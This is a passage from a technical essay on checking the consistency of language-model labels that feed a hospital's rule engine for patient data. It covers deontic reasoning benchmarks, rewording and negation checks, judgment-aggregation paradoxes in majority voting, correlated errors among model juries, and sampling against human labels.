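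Some of this is correct, since "you must not bring soup" does express a prohibition, if an odd one. The answers also depend heavily on which question is asked. When the researchers asked whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o answered "yes" for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Adding "must" still changed the answers of some other models. A program that looks for binding duties should therefore ask about binding duties, because "deontic" also covers casual advice.

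The effect seems to be stronger on labels than on reasoning about what follows from them. In 110 scenarios where someone couldn't fulfil a duty, adding "must" to the description of the duty made little difference to the models' answers about whether it still applied. Park and colleagues reduced the effect on labels by giving the models four worked examples with reasons. The average share of everyday sentences labelled deontic fell from 88% to 28%, while the share for sentences about real duties stayed at 95%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may react less to the keywords.

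The labels a model gives to related normative predicates also have to be compatible. If an act is obligatory, it is permitted, and if it isn't permitted, it isn't obligatory. These two inferences are logically equivalent, so a model that accepts one should accept the other. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested five models on 640 problems built from eleven such patterns. Most of the models, including GPT-4o, tended to accept the second inference but did worse on the first, and only Llama 3.3 70B did well on the first.

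The wording of the problems caused some of these failures. GPT-4o rejected the inference from "people must look after their health" to "people can choose to look after their health", on the grounds that a duty leaves no choice. Most English speakers would probably agree. "May" in a legal rule can be just as ambiguous. It can mean only that an act isn't forbidden, or also that a person is free not to do it. A norm base that treats obligation as implying permission needs the first meaning, and its questions should make this explicit.

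The benchmark's scoring is also debatable elsewhere. Standard deontic logic allows the step from "You must tell the truth" to "You must tell the truth or lie", which strikes most people as absurd. Ozeki and colleagues count accepting this step as an error, and the models tended to accept it. A logician might therefore not count some of the errors that lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 84%.

A clearer weakness is that GPT-4o did worse on norm problems that contradicted common sense, such as ones assuming that nobody has to care for their children. Without examples in the prompt, it got 72% of these problems right, compared with 94% of those that agreed with common sense. Real rules can be counterintuitive too, and a model may then conclude what seems reasonable instead of what the rule implies. One worked example for each pattern raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 97%.

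### From a specific label to a general one

The hospital's original labels violated an entailment, because the model answered that the message identified a patient but contained no personal data. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this kind of failure. It tests whether models respect the entailment that a response that breaks one rule in a set also breaks the set. The researchers used 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave and 500 conversations. They asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, about each rule separately and about the whole set at once.

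In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the chatbot said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when asked only about the rule against regulated advice, but found none when asked about all the rules together.

The overall verdict conflicted with the separate ones in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of the increase arises because more rules mean more chances for a stray "yes". Liao and colleagues didn't subtract a repeat baseline. But chance can't explain the direction of the changes. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, the violation rate differed significantly between the two settings, and was nearly always lower when the model saw the whole set.

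When a model had to list its verdict on every rule before judging the set, its overall verdict almost always matched that list but still conflicted with its verdicts from separate requests. Requiring the list reduced these conflicts for three models and increased them for two. Putting related questions in one prompt can therefore make the labels agree with each other without making them match the model's answers to each question asked alone.

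This is a harder version of the hospital's problem, because the general question covers dozens of rules, while "contains personal data" is a single concept that a model might handle much better. Hasan and colleagues tested simpler inferences, including ten valid types, such as from "must be at the party" to "is probably at the party". On questions without negation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of the valid inferences but also about a third of the invalid ones, while Opus 4.7 correctly judged 89% of the valid ones and 87% of the invalid ones. These scores may understate what the models can do, because the researchers turned reasoning off or down wherever they could. Even if a model accepts that one statement follows from another, it may not label both correctly in a real case.

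When specific and general labels conflict, the specific ones aren't always right. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) compares models' direct judgments about the risk of bias in medical trials with the judgments that follow by rule from their answers to detailed questions. For GPT-5.1, the direct judgment alone was right in 974 cases and the derived judgment alone in 245. But in one of the five assessment areas, the derived judgment was right about twice as often as the direct one. The hospital therefore couldn't assume that "identifies a patient" is the reliable label just because it is more specific.

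### Twenty pairs of predicates in one norm base

A rate of 5.69% sounds tolerable for one pair of predicates, but a norm base may have many. Suppose it has 20 opposed pairs and the model contradicts itself on each with GPT-5-mini's average probability. If the contradictions are independent, the chance of at least one in a given case is

$$1-(1-0.0569)^{20} \approx 0.69$$

So about 69% of the hospital's messages would have at least one contradictory pair of labels. At GPT-5's lowest rate, 2.1% on toxicity, about 35% of messages still would.

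Independence is unlikely, because a confusing message will probably cause trouble for several predicates at once. Suppose 10% of messages are hard, with a 40% chance of contradiction on each pair, while the rest have a chance of about 1.9% per pair. The average per pair is still 5.69%, but only about 38% of messages contain at least one contradiction. In the extreme case where all 20 pairs fail together, the share of messages with a contradiction falls to 5.69%. If contradictions instead tended to occur in different messages, that share could rise to 100%.

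The average number of contradictions per message is 1.14 in all of these cases, but dependence concentrates them in fewer messages. This helps a hospital whose staff read the messages with contradictions, since there are fewer to read, although the hard messages in the example have about eight contradictions each.

The results on rule sets suggest that the risks of conflict from different rules are substantially dependent. If every rule added an independent risk, a judge with conflicts in 10% of conversations for two rules would have conflicts in about 95% for 57 rules. The observed rates were between 40% and 80%. The comparison is rough, because a conversation that breaks one rule in both settings counts as consistent even if the verdicts on other rules differ.

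A hospital could remove all these contradictions by asking only one question from each pair, but the errors would remain. When a model gives the same answer for two contradictory predicates, exactly one of the two labels is wrong. At a rate of 5.69% of pairs, at least 2.8% of all labels must be wrong, even if every consistent pair is correct.

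## Which consistency checks help and what each one misses

A hospital that wants to keep using the model can check the model's labels before applying the norms. The table lists seven checks in the order a designer would probably add them. The first four need only more calls to the model, and the last two need staff.

| Check | Extra cost | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | one call | chance changes | errors the model repeats |
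| Ask in several wordings | one call per wording | wording instability | errors that survive rewording |
| Ask the negation | one call | a habit of "yes" or "no", an ignored "not" | a misread message |
| Swap the options | one call or none | a preference for a position | a preference for a word |
| Test labels against constraints | no calls | incompatible labels | wrong labels that fit together |
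| Refer unclear cases to a person | staff time per case | errors where answers vary | confident errors |
| Compare a sample with human labels | staff time per sample | the overall error rate | errors outside the sample |

### Asking again, in the same words and in new ones

Repeating a question once can easily miss unstable answers. If the model answers "yes" 80% of the time, two answers differ in only 32% of cases ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). It makes more sense to repeat questions on a sample of messages and estimate the repeat baseline for each predicate.

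Asking a question in several wordings shows whether the model's answer depends on the wording, which a designer can't learn from one prompt. Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing often changed a model's answers even to questions it had answered correctly in their original wording. Getting a few known cases right with one prompt therefore doesn't show that the prompt is safe.

An error that persists across rewordings is harder to deal with because the label looks reliable. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) gave seven models sentences from medical abstracts, with five paraphrases of each, and asked whether each described a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Each model gave the same wrong answer across most of the paraphrases on 60% to 75% of the questions.

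Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues think this shows that many of the sentences are ambiguous, citing hedges such as "may influence" in the ones that models got wrong. A simpler explanation is that the models, which were small and old, were bad at the task. Their accuracy was between 18% and 33%, where guessing gives 25%. Of the 1,434 sentences in the older set, 489 describe correlations, so a model that labelled every sentence a correlation would be consistently wrong on the other 66%, even if none was ambiguous.

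So we can't tell from the study how often a current model repeats an error, but it does show that a model's answers can agree across wordings and still have very low accuracy. Confidence was no better a guide. The most accurate model gave most of its answers a probability above 95% and was right a third of the time.

### Asking for the opposite

Asking each question's negation as well doubles the number of calls. This catches acquiescence (a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question) and cases where the model overlooks a "not". It doesn't catch a model that overlooks a patient's name and answers "no" to "contains personal data" and "yes" to "is free of personal data", because those answers are consistent even though both are wrong.

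*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses the opposite question to change the answer instead of only flagging a conflict. The procedure takes four calls. The model answers the question, then rewrites it in the opposite framing, for example changing "men are more rational than women" to "women are more emotional than men". It then writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly and revises its first answer.

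The DeFrame paper tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks of social bias. One benchmark, BBQ, describes a situation involving two people and leaves out the information needed to answer the question, so the right answer is always "unknown". The models' bias was about twice as large for negatively framed questions as for positively framed ones. DeFrame reduced the gap between the two framings by 92% on average, and the bias itself by 93%.

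The table shows the gap for Llama 3.1 8B as Lim and colleagues added steps one at a time. The first three columns of figures come from BBQ, and the last comes from a benchmark of harmful replies.

| Steps added to the first answer | Disability | Gender | Race | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Revision and guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
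| Revision, guideline and opposite framing | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement came from asking the model to reconsider. The opposite framing helped a lot with disability and only slightly elsewhere.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the hospital. Anything that pushes a model towards answering "unknown" improves its score on these BBQ questions, but the hospital needs a "yes" when a message names a patient. The main results also cover only small models. There may also be no safer framing for the hospital to settle on, because negative questions produced more bias on BBQ while positive ones produced more harmful replies on the other benchmark.

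### Swapping the options

The program can print the options as both "yes or no" and "no or yes" to check whether their order changes the judgment. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had eight models judge which of two answers was better, then reversed the order of the answers. The smallest model changed 32% of its verdicts, and MiniMax's models changed 12% to 15%. Order had much less effect on the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, so this check matters less than it used to.

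Varying the order also requires no extra model calls if the program does it across wordings it already planned to use. The program then has to balance the orders and record them so that the designer can separate the effect of order from the effect of wording.

Swapping the options can expose a fault in the program as well as in the model. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which two models debated, the program recorded option A whenever it couldn't parse a first reply. In the hospital's records, such a default would look like a preference for the first option, and swapping the options would reverse the label.

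### Six hundred calls for one message

Suppose the hospital's norm base has 30 predicates. Asking about each one in five wordings, with two polarities (the question and its negation) and two repeats, takes

$$30 \times 5 \times 2 \times 2 = 600$$

calls for every message. Recent prices give an idea of what that means. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several models judge the same 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion. Dividing the total cost by that number gives about 0.04 cents per verdict for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.4 cents for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, 600 calls would cost about 22 cents with Luna and $2.46 with Gemini. A hospital with 10,000 messages a day would pay roughly $2,200 or $24,600 a day. Jev, a typed decision model, would cost less than a cent per message.

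Most of these calls can't affect the outcome. For example, a norm might be violated ($V$) exactly when a message discloses a patient's data ($D$) and the patient has not consented ($N$). If the label for $D$ is "no", there is no violation whatever the label for $N$, so the program only needs to check $D$ thoroughly.

The same idea works for the whole norm base. The program asks about each predicate once, applies the norms, and looks for a small set of labels that guarantees the verdict however the others turn out. It then runs the remaining 19 checks on the labels in that set. If there are four of them, the total is

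$$30 + 4 \times 19 = 106$$

calls, a saving of 82%. If a check overturns one of the four labels, the program has to find a new set and carry on.

To reduce checking, a program can reverse one label at a time and check only those that change the verdict. It then checks neither label when $D$ and $N$ are both "no", because reversing either one alone still gives "no violation". If both labels are wrong, perhaps because the model misunderstood the message, the hospital misses a violation.

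The 30 first answers are worth keeping even when the norms don't need them, because the constraints can still expose conflicts among them.

### Voting over wordings

The program now has up to 20 answers about a predicate and needs one label. The obvious method is a majority vote, with each negated answer converted first. But voting on each predicate separately can create contradictions that weren't there before. Suppose the program asks about $D$, $N$ and $V$ in three wordings:

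| | $D$ (discloses) | $N$ (no consent) | $V$ (violation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Wording 2 | yes | no | no |
| Wording 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each row, or ballot, respects the definition of $V$. The majority doesn't, because it affirms both conditions for a violation and denies the violation.

Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Two of three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one judge finds both. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on each premise separately, but not if it votes directly on liability.

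List and Pettit proved that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the result in terms of three properties that most people would want a voting rule to have. The rule treats all voters alike, treats all statements alike, and decides each statement using only the votes on that statement. When the statements include two conditions and their conjunction, no rule with these properties can guarantee a coherent result.

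Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe identified the sets of statements for which majority voting is still safe. A minimal contradiction is a set of statements that can't all be true but would be compatible if any one were removed. With an odd number of coherent ballots, the majority is guaranteed to be coherent if and only if every minimal contradiction has at most two members.

If a majority accepts one statement and a majority accepts another, the two majorities overlap, so at least one ballot accepts both. That ballot is coherent, so the two statements can't contradict each other. With three statements the argument fails, because each ballot can reject a different one. This happens in the table, where the minimal contradiction is $\{D, N, \neg V\}$. Wording 1 rejects $\neg V$, wording 2 rejects $N$ and wording 3 rejects $D$, so each statement still gets two votes out of three.

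The hospital's original predicates pass this test. Their minimal contradictions are "identifies a patient" with "no personal data", "personal data" with "anonymous", and "identifies a patient" with "anonymous". In general, constraints that relate only two predicates at a time are safe, while a predicate defined by two conditions joined with "and" usually isn't. Endriss notes that checking an arbitrary set of formulas is computationally very hard in the worst case.

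The guarantee also requires each ballot to be coherent, and a language model's ballots often aren't. If all three wordings produced the hospital's original labels (identifies a patient, no personal data, anonymous), the majority result would be just as incoherent.

### Ways around the incoherent majority

The simplest remedy is to vote only on $D$ and $N$ and let the rule engine derive $V$. For the table, this yields a violation although two of the three ballots found none. The alternative is to vote on $V$ alone. Suppose every label for $D$ and $N$ is right 80% of the time, errors are independent, and each ballot's $V$ follows from its other two labels:

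| True situation | Violation found by voting on $D$ and $N$ | Violation found by voting on $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure without consent | 80% | 70% |
| No disclosure, no consent | 9% | 7% |

Voting on the conditions catches more real violations but also raises slightly more false alarms. It seems the better choice for a hospital, and it also gives staff a reason for each verdict. The two methods would disagree in about 10% of the real violations, and these are exactly the cases where a vote on all three predicates would be incoherent.

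The designer could also require more than a bare majority. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) gives a rule under which $n$ coherent ballots can't produce a contradiction: a statement needs more than $n - n/k$ votes, where $k$ is the size of the largest minimal contradiction. With five wordings and $k=3$, a label needs four votes. A predicate whose votes split three to two gets no label, so the program has to treat it as a gap or refer it to a person.

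Another option is to choose the coherent set of labels that differs least from the ballots. The three ballots in the table tie under this rule, because each differs from the other two in four places in total. One ballot records a violation and the other two don't, so the rule doesn't determine whether there was one.

Whether averaging avoids the problem depends on what the designer averages. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of three economists who each estimate productivity, employment and GDP, with GDP equal to the product of the other two. Their average estimates break that equation, and so do their medians. Averages of coherent yes/no ballots stay coherent if we read them as probabilities. The table gives $D$ and $N$ each a probability of 2/3 and $V$ a probability of 1/3, which is possible if $D$ and $N$ hold together a third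 of the time. The contradiction returns only when the program rounds each number to "yes" or "no".

### Voters who make the same mistakes

Voting is supposed to improve accuracy as well. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the classical argument dating back to Condorcet. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With five independent voters who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

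Repeated answers from one model are far from independent. When Yang and colleagues asked the same judge several times, with settings that made its answers more random, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Their formula implies that, at a correlation of 0.7, a group of five voters who are each right 80% of the time is right only 81% of the time.

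The reported example is weaker evidence. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time with one, three and five votes, but a model that does worse than a coin toss shouldn't benefit from voting at all. The predictions for all the single-model juries are better evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points, while the formula with the measured correlation was never off by more than two.

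Different wordings should be less correlated than repeats of the same one, but probably not by enough. Statisticians convert $n$ votes with an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors into an effective number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt. Together, the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If wordings are as correlated as judges from one family, five wordings are worth 1.6 independent votes, compared with 2.1 for five judges from different families.

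Using several model families helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models were worth 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

A vote among models is more accurate than its best member on some tasks and less accurate on others. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than every member. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests plausibility judgments on only 30 items of one type, a jury of the five weaker judges scored 33%, while its best member scored 47%.

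These models graded texts or answered questions rather than supplying facts to norms, so the correlations could differ for the hospital's predicates. Using several wordings still helps if the hospital treats a split vote as a warning and doesn't take a unanimous vote as proof that the answer is correct.

### Errors that satisfy every constraint

Testing labels against the constraints requires no further model calls, and a solver can then repair any conflict. How many errors the test catches depends on which ones occur together. Suppose a message identifies a patient, so the right labels are $I$ yes, $P$ yes and $A$ no. If the model gets only $P$ or only $A$ wrong, the labels violate a constraint. If it gets only $I$ wrong, they don't, but sharing is still forbidden. If it gets all three wrong, the labels satisfy both constraints, and adding constraints between the same three predicates wouldn't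 help, because the same labels would be right for some other message.

### Referring unclear cases

The program can pass a case to a second reader, rather than force a label, when the model's answers vary, when its confidence is low, or when the model, asked to verify and to refute a statement, does both (a glut) or neither (a gap). The second reader can be another model or a member of staff, but there is good evidence that another model adds little.

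Rao and Callison-Burch simulated systems that kept a typed decision model's confident verdicts and used a language model to decide the rest. On nine sets of texts with human judgments, no combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with the best possible confidence cut-offs, chosen using the right answers. More expensive language models didn't do better as the second judge.

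The two kinds of model often made the same errors. When Jev was wrong with high confidence, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other typed model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Referring hard cases to a stronger model can still save money, because the cheap model handles the easy ones.

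Referring cases to people is more promising, but it only helps with the cases they see. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports results for nine judges on what works out to be 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 and all nine were wrong on 51. A hospital that referred every item on which some judges were right and others wrong would send staff 659 items and keep 341, of which 15% would be judged wrongly. If the nine judges had disagreed about which wrong label to give, some of those 51 would have been referred too.

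One response is to refer cases based on the consequences of an error as well as on disagreement. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system in which a panel of models checks factual claims without access to sources. When the panel accepts a claim and the risk of a shared error is high, the system checks the claim against evidence. The hospital could also have staff read some of the messages that the model labelled as free of personal data under every wording, because an error shared by all the wordings would lead to an improper disclosure.

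### Comparing a sample with human labels

None of the other checks measures how often the labels are right. To measure that, people have to label a sample of messages without seeing the model's answers. The hospital needs about 460 messages to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points. If the model makes no errors on 300 messages for a predicate, its true error rate for that predicate is probably below 1%. Checking 300 messages for each of 30 predicates takes 9,000 human labels, so it makes sense to begin with the predicates that determine the most verdicts.

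Agreement between models can't replace checking against human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch had models rate seven sets of texts on ordered scales, and on all seven the models agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On one set of chatbot replies, the average agreement was 0.66 between models and 0.31 between models and people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

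The same replies show why accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Always giving the most suitable fixed rating was right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models, though Decider reached 63%. If 95% of the hospital's messages contain no personal data, a program that always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time without preventing a single disclosure. The sample therefore needs enough messages with personal data to count how many the model misses.

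The hospital also has to count each message as one observation, however many times it calls the model, because twenty answers about one message mostly repeat the same evidence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows how misleading pooling such answers can be. In repeated samples of 100 pairs of responses, the result was statistically significant 79% of the time when each of the ten judges' votes was treated as a separate observation, but only 52% of the time when each pair was treated as one.

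Human labels also contain errors. On one set of technical questions, Yang and colleagues found that the best model's agreement with the human labels was 0.62, slightly higher than people's agreement with each other, which was 0.56. With labels like these, a disagreement doesn't show whether the model or the person was wrong. It may mean that the two understood the predicate differently, for example if staff count a room number as personal data and the prompt doesn't mention room numbers. The hospital would then have to clarify its definition before it could measure anything.
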